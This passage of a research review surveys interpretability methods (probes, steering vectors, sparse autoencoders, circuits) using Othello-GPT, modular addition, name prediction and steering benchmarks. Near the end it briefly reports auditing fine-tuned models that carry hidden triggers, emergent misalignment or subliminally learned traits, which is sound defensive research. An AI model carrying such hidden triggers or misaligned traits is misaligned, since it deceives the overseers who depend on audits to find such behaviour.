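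It would count against the hypothesis if the vectors were very different on a task concentrated in a few heads, or very similar on one that involved hundreds. Refusal already gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis, because the vectors that Cheng and colleagues studied act through largely the same tenth of a model's connections but point in quite different directions.

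## Cases where the correct answer is known: board games, arithmetic and name prediction

For refusal, misalignment and in-context learning, researchers can check one method only against another. Board games and arithmetic also have a known correct answer.

### Othello: one board described in two ways

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the same color. The disc on a square can therefore change color many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show its current color.

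Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules, yet the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Another version, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorization can't explain the result.

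Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, while nonlinear probes (small neural networks) misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. The model seemed to track the board, but not with directions in its activations, which looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

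*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same model with different labels, which marked each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels.

A little algebra shows why the labels mattered so much. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if white. The disc is black when m and t are equal. Suppose a linear probe can read both and computes

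score = w₁m + w₂t + b

where a positive score means black. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have scores that add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both, but a small neural network can.

The linear probe's accuracy on colors fits this explanation. About 53% of squares in the data were empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of the others would be right about 53 + 47/2 ≈ 76% of the time. Both teams' linear probes scored between 75% and 80%. The probes had probably learned which squares were occupied but very little about the color of the discs on them.

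Both teams found that editing the model's representation of the board changed its predictions to match the altered board. Li and colleagues used gradient descent through their nonlinear probe to edit the model's activations as if one disc had changed color, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When Nanda and colleagues added a "mine" or "yours" direction instead, the average was 0.10. The teams disagreed only about the form of the representation, because they had chosen different concepts to label the discs. Both sets of labels describe the board correctly, so knowing the true state of a game is not enough to determine which variables a model uses to track it.

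*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the probing results against simple summaries of the moves that don't simulate flips. The best summary amounts to the board as it would look if no disc had ever changed color. A probe could get some of its accuracy from information like this, even if the language model doesn't track flips. The study concludes that the evidence for an internal model of the board is strongest when discs are labeled "mine" and "yours".

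### What circuits and SAEs add in Othello

The model's attention heads provide separate evidence for those labels, visible without a probe. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, switching between odd and even moves at each turn.

For empty squares, Nanda and colleagues matched a probe direction to the model components that write it. A square stops being empty when somebody plays on it, and first-layer heads copy each played move to later positions. They used the model's weights to calculate the vector that a head would write for each move, then compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine for the best-matching head was −0.862, compared with a typical chance magnitude of about 0.04 in 512 dimensions. The sign is negative because the two vectors have opposite meanings. Few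 comparisons between a top-down direction and a model's components find a match nearly this strong.

Even so, the model's representation of the board is not always a step in computing legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which the model's legal moves were all correct. From about the middle of a game, the moves sometimes came first, and more often toward the end. A shortcut may work when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 mistakes. The model therefore probably has more than one way of finding legal moves, which probe accuracy alone, even at 99.6%, could not have shown.

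SAEs and related methods can find the distinction between "mine" and "yours" without labels. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) trained dictionaries on the outputs of Othello-GPT's attention and MLP blocks. The middle layers contained features for one's own piece or an opponent's piece on a particular square, and a later MLP contained features for legal moves. These features included every type that earlier probing had found.

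Finding every type of feature is easier than finding every feature. The forum post *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* describes an earlier search for single latents that accurately identified one state of one square. The search found good latents for only 33 of the 192 combinations (64 squares with three states each).

The sparsity penalty may explain much of the shortfall. Every square is always in one of its three states, so a dictionary with one latent per combination would need 64 active latents on every turn. An SAE can save some by learning latents for patterns that cover several squares. Suppose four latents each respond to a different quarter of the positions in which a certain square is "mine", and never respond otherwise. Each has perfect precision but a recall of only 25%, so its F1 score, which combines the two, is

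2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4

Each of the four would fail a strict test, but together they identify the state perfectly. The post therefore examines whether a whole set of latents can reconstruct the board.

Researchers still disagree about how SAEs compare with probes here. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained SAEs on chess and Othello models at a layer where linear probes read many properties of the board accurately. Since the layer contains this information, the SAE is at fault if it misses one of these properties. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) favors SAEs because it found that they separate compositional features more robustly, while probes mainly detect whatever helps with classification. These judgments are compatible and fit the DeepMind team's view that SAEs are most useful for discovery.

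### Two ways to add on a circle

Addition on a clock face wraps around, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12. Small networks trained to add modulo some number n often place the numbers on circles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, and an angle w = 360° × k/n, they represent a as the point

(cos wa, sin wa)

and b in the same way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that networks with this representation can run two different algorithms.

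The Clock algorithm adds the angles. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points, using identities such as

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza algorithm never multiplies the two inputs. It averages the two points, which gives

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

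This point usually lies inside the circle, in a direction set by half the sum. The MLP then doubles the angle, and as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the final score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The correct answer still wins, but by a margin that depends on the difference between a and b. Three sums on a 12-hour clock, all with the answer 2, illustrate this for k = 1:

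| Sum | Clock: score for the correct answer | Pizza: score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their average is the center, which has no direction. A Pizza network has to rely on other frequencies for such pairs. At k = 2, for example, 10 and 4 fall on the same point, and the factor is 1.

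A probe would find the same circles for a and b in both kinds of network, and could find the angle of the sum near the output of both. Finding the same representations in two networks is therefore weak evidence that they use the same circuit. To tell the algorithms apart, researchers have to test what happens between the inputs and the output. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two measures used in earlier work. Distance irrelevance measures how little the scores depend on a − b. Gradient symmetricity tests whether small changes to the two inputs have the same effect, as they must in a Pizza network, because only the sum of the two points reaches the MLP.

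Whether Clock and Pizza are different also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem implies that a number from 0 to 11 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons similarly narrows down the answer, and several groups together single out one. For instance, in one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, neurons with a frequency of 15 that respond strongly to a number also respond to the numbers four above and four below it, because 59/15 is about 4. The paper finds the same pattern in a Clock network.

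Comparing circuits therefore requires deciding how much detail counts. Two networks can share representations and an abstract strategy but differ in the operations that connect them, and that difference affects predictions. Unlike a Clock network, a Pizza network should assign less confidence to its answer for 10 + 4 than for 7 + 7 at the frequency in the table.

### Three accounts of addition in language models

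Language models add ordinary numbers, which don't wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalized helix, which combines circles with a straight line. For example, a circle with a period of 10 would give a number's last digit, and the number's position along the line would give its rough size. They propose that the models use the Clock algorithm to turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b. In their experiments, changing the helix strongly affected addition and subtraction and also affected multiplication and integer division.

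In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues traced circuits down to single neurons and argued that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit the pattern. No single neuron computes the sum, but the combined effect of enough of them favors the right answer.

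Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, while another computes the last digit. For 36 + 59, the last digit is 5, so if the rough estimate places the answer between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95.

These accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is active at one point on a circle with a period of 10, and one that responds to sums between 88 and 97 is active along one stretch of the line. Both neurons could therefore read from a helix, and a researcher could equally well describe them as heuristics. The last-digit path also performs addition modulo 10, which is well suited to a circular representation.

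The accounts still differ over what happens between the inputs and the answer. The Clock algorithm combines two helices in the same way for all numbers, whereas a bag of heuristics could handle different ranges of numbers differently. A helix at the start and another at the end would fit either account, as the small networks show. Kantamneni and Tegmark also use helices to model the outputs of heads and MLPs and the inputs to single neurons. But a neuron's input could fit a helix well even if the neuron were only one of many heuristics.

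Errors might better distinguish the accounts. If the model uses a bag of heuristics, removing the neurons that respond to one pattern should cause mistakes mainly on sums with that pattern. If it uses a single algorithm, damaging one circle should cause the same kind of mistake, such as a wrong last digit, across the whole range of numbers.

### Name prediction: SAE latents against a known circuit

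A model should complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced it to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others pass on John's identity and position, which steers the "name mover" heads away from "John", so they copy "Mary" to the output.

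Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this circuit to decide which features an SAE should find. They described each sentence by the name to predict, the repeated name and the order in which the names appear. At each head, the vector for "the name to predict is John" is the average activation on sentences where this is true minus the average on all sentences. The head's activation should then be roughly

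overall average + name to predict + repeated name + order.

To replace John with Mary, they subtracted John's vector and added Mary's. As a check, they patched in the activation from a real sentence that differed only in that name and compared the model's next word. The two interventions agreed more than 80% of the time for every attribute and every group of heads tested. (For the repeated name, making no change at all often agreed just as well, so those results say little.)

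The vectors are differences in means, a top-down tool, but the locations and concepts they were applied to came from a circuit analysis. Their success supports the idea that the two approaches can describe the same features. It also depended on the circuit analysis, since without it nobody would have known to separate a name's identity from its position at those heads.

At first, SAEs controlled the model less well than the averages did, even when Makelov and colleagues trained them on activations from these sentences. SAEs they trained on ordinary web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents for a clear effect, which could amount to replacing nearly the whole activation. These SAEs did about as well as ones trained on the task with their directions fixed at random.

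The published version, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), is more favorable to SAEs. Newer types of SAE, trained on the task, were competitive with the averages when the researchers removed one latent and added another. But the researchers had set the number of active latents in the best type to three, which matches the three attributes. Someone studying an unfamiliar behavior would not know what number to choose.

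Two smaller tests support the same conclusion. In a task about comparing years, swapping two latents from a task-trained SAE gave the same prediction as patching 90% of the time, compared with 38% when nothing was changed. In a small model trained on children's stories, the SAEs were trained on general text rather than on the task, and changing as many as eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the averages. Knowing the task in advance probably explains a good part of the SAEs' success.

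Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE can miss a feature just because another feature in the same activation is slightly stronger. At one name-mover head, the activation represents both the name to predict and the repeated name, and removing either has a similar effect on the model's prediction. At the best settings, SAEs learned a reasonably accurate latent for 81–85% of the names to predict but for at most 10% of the repeated names. The vectors for the names to predict were slightly longer than those for the repeated names. When the researchers shrank the longer vectors, the SAEs learned latents for more of the repeated names.

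SAEs also made the opposite error. They often split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences and had no evident meaning. In a toy model of the problem, splitting lowered the SAE's training loss, so more data would not necessarily prevent it.

### A benchmark for circuits and variables

The circuit for name prediction is well studied, but researchers inferred it from the model and could have made mistakes. In their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore included a model they had trained to use a circuit they designed. The benchmark tests methods for finding circuits and, separately, methods for finding variables such as the position of an answer.

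Mueller and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the designed circuit's true connections above false ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. The best attribution method scored 0.81, while patching each connection directly scored only 0.28, even though attribution is meant to approximate direct patching. But in GPT-2 Small, direct patching found circuits that matched the full model's behavior almost perfectly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that direct patching scored low on the designed circuit because it was slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because testing one connection at a time can miss effects that depend on several connections together. The two results come from different models, but they suggest that a circuit can reproduce a behavior without containing the right connections.

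The benchmark tests for variables with swaps like those in Potts's example of 2 × (3 + 5). To test whether a model carries the one, a researcher runs it on 17 + 25 and replaces the supposed carry variable with its value from 30 + 47, where the ones digits don't produce a carry. If the model uses such a variable and the researcher has found it, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

Distributed alignment search, which learns new directions for each variable, did best overall. The alternatives learned which features to swap from a fixed set, either the activation's own coordinates, its main axes of variation or SAE latents. The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the expected result, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

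| What the researchers swapped | Position of the right answer, Gemma 2 2B | Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions (alignment search) | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Selected coordinates | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE latents | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

SAE latents were no better than plain coordinates, which there is no particular reason to regard as features. All the methods except the whole-activation swap used correct answers during training, so a lack of supervision can't explain the gap. The SAEs were general-purpose and may not have contained suitable latents. This agrees with Makelov and colleagues' results for SAEs trained on web text.

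The result for name prediction was more encouraging. Mueller and colleagues looked for the position and the identity of the repeated name in the four heads that pass on the signal to ignore that name. Assigning position to three whole heads and identity to the fourth worked better than any other way of dividing the two variables among whole heads. Assigning each variable to directions within the heads predicted the model's preferences still more accurately. The directions were therefore consistent with the circuit and added detail to it.

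The methods clearly failed on the carry variable, with every method near chance in Gemma and only limited success in Llama. Mueller and colleagues allow that these models may have no such variable, or may not represent it linearly. The parallel paths in Claude suggest how a model could add without one. Combining a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit gives 95 for 36 + 59, and nothing in that process needs to record a carry. Carrying the one is a correct way to add, but a model may use another method, just as Othello-GPT did not have to use black and white as its categories.

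### Newer results on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used the benchmark. One team added nonlinear steps to the training of alignment search. In Llama, its average score rose from 75 to 84 for a city's continent and from 58 to 70 for its country. The carry score did not improve, going from 54 to 53. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find variables that the model doesn't have, so higher scores need further checks. Even a linear subspace can change the answer through a route unrelated to the variable.

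Methods that learn features without labels have also improved. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by the region they lie in and local directions within it. Its features beat alignment search on the continent task, and in Llama they came within two points of it on the other tasks. The weak scores of SAE latents may therefore reflect a problem with SAEs more than with unsupervised learning.

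*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, November 2026) replaced the correct answers used in training with the model's own. The researcher lists the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and the method reads the model's probability for each answer. At its best layer, the method matched or beat the published scores for alignment search in nearly all the multiple-choice and addition tests, though the two methods scored equally well when trained on the same data for the same time. It did worse on facts about cities. It also had trouble finding the carry variable, averaging 38 in Gemma and 52 in Llama, where random directions score 26.

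One of their experiments shows that training on correct answers can slightly raise a method's benchmark score while making it describe the model less well. They trained directions for the position of the chosen answer in Gemma on school science questions, about a fifth of which the model got wrong. They then swapped the values along these directions between questions. When Gemma had answered the source question wrongly, directions trained on its own probabilities transferred the wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on the correct answers. On the benchmark, which scores methods only on questions the model answers correctly, the directions trained on correct answers did slightly better (71.45 against 70.03).

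Muratore and Mathis also changed how the answer options were labeled. Directions learned with the original letters worked perfectly when both questions used lowercase letters. Inserting position information from a digit-labeled question into a letter-labeled one changed the answer at least 92% of the time, but answers to digit-labeled questions followed the swap less than half the time. Gemma still answered 95% of digit-labeled questions correctly, so it seems to have another way of finding the answer when the labels are digits. As with Othello-GPT late in a game, the methods had found a real variable that the model did not always need.

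## Does the direction that reads a concept also control it?

A probe and a steering vector for the same concept can both capture real features of the model even when they point in different directions, because recognizing a concept and acting on it are different tasks.

### Three good directions for one concept

Suppose an activation has only three coordinates, x, y and z. Let c be 1 when a text is about baseball and 0 when it isn't. Let n and m be two unrelated influences, such as how formal the text is, with the same averages whether or not the text is about baseball. The model computes

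x = c + n, y = n, z = c + m

and a later layer reads only z, making the word "baseball" more likely as z rises.

The best classifier computes x − y, which equals c exactly because n cancels, so its direction is (1, −1, 0). The difference in means is (1, 0, 1), because n and m average out. The steering vector with the most effect for its length is (0, 0, 1), since the later layer uses only the third coordinate. The difference in means has a cosine of 0.5 with the classifier's direction and 0.71 with the steering vector. The classifier's direction is perpendicular to the steering vector, so adding it to the activation would not make the model any more likely to mention baseball, even though the classifier never makes a mistake.

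A probe can read a concept perfectly and have no effect on behavior even when the model uses the concept. This happens in the example, where the probe reads the concept from coordinates where the noise cancels. A researcher could discover this by measuring how much each coordinate changes on average as the probe's reading goes from 0 to 1. Here, x and z rise by 1 and y stays the same, which recovers the difference in means.

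Haufe and colleagues pointed out in a 2014 neuroimaging paper that a classifier's weights may partly reflect things other than the concept it detects. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) applies this point to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Each SAE latent has an encoder direction for reading and a decoder direction for writing. Because the encoder works like a set of classifiers, the paper treats the decoder direction as the feature.

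### Good readers that steer badly

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured reading and steering for the same concepts. They used two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of an SAE's latents. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them GPT-4o-mini responses that included the concept and half Gemma's ordinary responses.

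The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so chance is 0.5. The test included difficult texts that used related words in a different sense. For steering, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept, and another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and reported results on the other five.

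| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept in the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| LoRA (a small trained addition to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
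| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference in means detected the concept equally well, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well. Choosing SAE latents with the training examples, instead of by label, closed about nine-tenths of their detection gap with the difference in means but did not improve steering.

ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can both read a concept and control it. In the baseball example, (1, −1, 1) would be a reasonable compromise, because it reads 2c + m and also raises z. Optimizing only for reading would not favor it over (1, −1, 0).

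The detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a probe could have learned partly to tell the two writers apart, which would not help with steering. Doing so would, however, have lowered the probe's score on the difficult test texts, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote. A vector that Wu and colleagues trained purely to make the desired responses more likely came last in steering, at 0.026. A low steering score can therefore reflect how researchers trained or scaled a vector as well as its direction.

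### SAE latents as probes

Labels caused much of the SAEs' problem with detection, so SAEs might detect concepts better when researchers use data to select latents and combine several of them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on those latents alone.

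They then asked whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five standard methods, including an ordinary linear probe. For each task, the researcher would choose the method that did best on validation data and use it on the test set. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options would slightly lower average test performance.

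Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to do better than ordinary linear probes when the data was poor, because a short list of meaningful latents should make it harder to learn a coincidence. But SAE probes gave no average gain on training sets with as few as two examples, or on sets where one class made up only 5% of the data. They also did no better when the researchers flipped up to half of the labels. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse.

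One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". One of the eight latents with the largest differences was for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. A probe that used only the most relevant latent generalized slightly better than one that used all eight. A readable latent can therefore pick up a coincidence in the training data, as an ordinary probe can, though its description makes the mistake easier to spot.

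These results are evidence against SAEs as a practical way to read known concepts. They are weaker evidence on whether latents are features the model uses, because an ordinary probe can combine any coordinates that improve its predictions, including some that no later layer uses.

### Latents that respond and latents that write

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the latents used for steering in AxBench were often the wrong kind. They gave each latent two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most according to the logit lens. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they strongly amplified the latent while running the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured how much this promoted the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens.

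One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. When Arad and colleagues turned it up, the model began repeating "school". Another latent, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top five tokens are all forms of the word "hair", and turning it up to a suitable strength made the model describe a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

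The first latent's effect makes sense if the latent represents "the current word is *primary*", because later layers would then predict a word that often comes next, such as "school". The latent does control the model, but a researcher who expected the model to write about primary things would call the steering a failure. Arad and colleagues similarly found that a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

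In a sample of 6,800 latents from the two Gemma models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in roughly the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. The layer a researcher chooses therefore partly determines whether its latents are better for reading or for steering.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test in the 9B model, leaving out latents with low output scores.

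| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their baseline is AxBench's published scores. Compared with the unfiltered scores in their own rerun, the filtered scores were about 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The rest of the gain appeared before any filtering, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or the grading model was inconsistent. Filtering also removed the concepts whose latents scored poorly, while the published ReFT-r1 scores cover every concept. A fair comparison would rerun ReFT-r1 on the concepts that remained.

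The distinction still helps explain AxBench's results. Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept would tend to favor input latents, which could improve detection without improving steering. The distinction may also explain why attribution did better than changes in activation at finding latents that steer misalignment.

### What the 2026 reply changed

In their reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen kept its grading system but changed how they labeled latents. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on a large share of the words in posts with a given tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. They tuned the strength separately for each latent.

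With these labels, SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but scored below prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their original labels, the results were roughly as poor as in AxBench. Better labels and selection therefore account for much of the improvement.

Tuning the strength for each latent probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but in the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept.

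The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts and nobody trained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests that the tags were easier and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The reply also selected its best matches, while AxBench started from a random sample of concepts. The reply therefore shows that some latents steer well toward simple topics, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for whatever topic a researcher needs. In Llama 3.1 8B, Jørgensen and Hansen could not get good steering.

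When they removed the output score from the selection, steering got only slightly worse, so latents chosen purely for when they were active still tended to produce the matching topic. Arad and colleagues found that input scores are a poor guide to steering, but those scores measure whether a latent responds to the same individual tokens that it promotes, while the tags describe the topic of a whole post. A latent that stays active throughout a discussion of baseball is more likely to represent the topic than one that responds to a single word.

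*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that statistical scores alone are a poor way to choose latents. Among the top-scoring latents, those close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well. So a probe can help choose latents for steering, even though AxBench's probes were poor steering vectors themselves.

### When a label is the wrong guide

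*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language* (Xie, 2025) compared single latents with the average difference in activations between prompts with and without an instruction. To find latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Xie listed those most active at the last token of each kind of prompt and kept the ones that appeared only in the list for prompts with the instruction.

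For the instruction to answer in JSON, a data format, the difference vector produced valid answers 97.6% of the time. Three latents with descriptions related to JSON did so 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of the time, and adding the word "JSON" to the prompt worked 67.1% of the time. For answers in lowercase, the difference vector scored 95.6%, while two latents with descriptions about other things, such as audio and punctuation, scored 91.1% and 92.2%. A researcher going by the descriptions would have expected the JSON latents to do better than these two.

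Xie reports that SAE steering did better than the difference vector on mathematical reasoning and about as well overall on following instructions. On mathematics, Xie gradually weakened the steering during each answer, because constant steering with a latent often made the model repeat itself. The best method evidently depends on the task, though these results come from single runs.

Even a label that has passed a steering test may hold only at one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active where the model explained that it was only an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Turning the latent up should have produced more of them, but at a strength of 500 the model began to speak like a contemplative philosopher, and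 at 1,000 the disclaimers had disappeared. Turning down a similar latent in Gemma 2 2B replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we".

Hewitt optimized a vector to have different effects at different strengths, whereas these latents came from SAEs trained on general data. But the Qwen result is less clean than the Gemma result. A strength of 500 is about a third of the typical length of Qwen's activations, so it may be outside the range that ordinary text produces. The philosopher's answers were fully coherent in only a minority of cases, and a search through the 50 top-ranked latents found no other coherent switch.

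Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that testing latents one at a time can hide what they do. Three latents in Qwen seemed to concern philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tire intact, but suppressing all three made the model fill some of these texts with placeholders. This happened in 7 of 72 answers under a strict test, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by a similar amount. The latents apparently also contribute to ordinary writing, which would be hard to guess from the passages where they are most active.

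### Effects that depend on the context

A latent can have a consistent role without consistently promoting the same words. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied latents from three types of SAE. They removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Very few latents changed the scores in a consistent direction.

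The effects were most scattered for latents involved in operations such as copying. In one task, the prompt contains a sequence of random words and then repeats part of it, and the model has to give the word that came next the first time. Removing a latent that helps with copying lowers the score of whichever word should be copied, which may be "enlarged" in one prompt and another word in the next. The effects of latents for facts, such as the country a city is in, were less scattered but usually still covered several directions.

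Hoang and colleagues conclude that a latent can be readable and have a causal effect without providing a stable direction for steering. But they measured only the final word scores, so they could have missed a consistent effect inside the model. For example, a copying latent might affect later attention heads in the same way every time, while the output varies because those heads copy different words.

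Goel, Kauvar and Turner traced the downstream effects of features to explain such differences (*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, 2026). They asked a Claude model for the color of grass and found two features that seemed to represent green. Both were active on the same token and promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect.

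The second feature mostly connects to later features for the numerical color codes that programmers use. When the researchers suppressed this feature and asked for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue. The feature did control the model's answer, but only when the question depended on those connections.

Goel and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change the answer to a given prompt. They scored Claude's ranking of each group by the position of the correct feature, where 0 is first, 1 is last and guessing averages 0.5. Given only the passages that activated each feature, Claude averaged 0.457. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved the average to 0.446, while adding its later connections instead improved it to 0.381. All three together gave 0.355. The test is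 small and preliminary, and the gain is modest, but it shows how circuit analysis can help explain why one direction steers and a similar one does not.

### Single neurons against trained tools

An MLP neuron reads with one set of weights, which determines when it is active, and writes with another. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap point out that an automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. The neuron looks like a mixture of unrelated subjects until one examines what it writes.

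In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether such neurons could replace trained tools in safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that most activated each one, automated descriptions of it, and readouts of its output. The method required no training or labeled examples. Shone did the research in Anthropic's fellowship program.

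They generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. The baseball example would predict this difference. A classifier can combine many coordinates to cancel noise more flexibly than a single neuron can, but this gives it no advantage in steering.

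The result also makes neurons a more plausible link between directions and circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE latents, so using neurons need not make circuits harder to read.

Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models. Some of the fine-tuned models had hidden triggers, some had emergent misalignment, and some had picked up traits through subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait that is not explicit in its training data. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, and that examining neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors. The first finding agrees with the evidence that emergent misalignment draws on structure that exists before fine-tuning. Comparing neurons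 also gives researchers a way to look for the parts of a model that write a misalignment direction without first computing the direction.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

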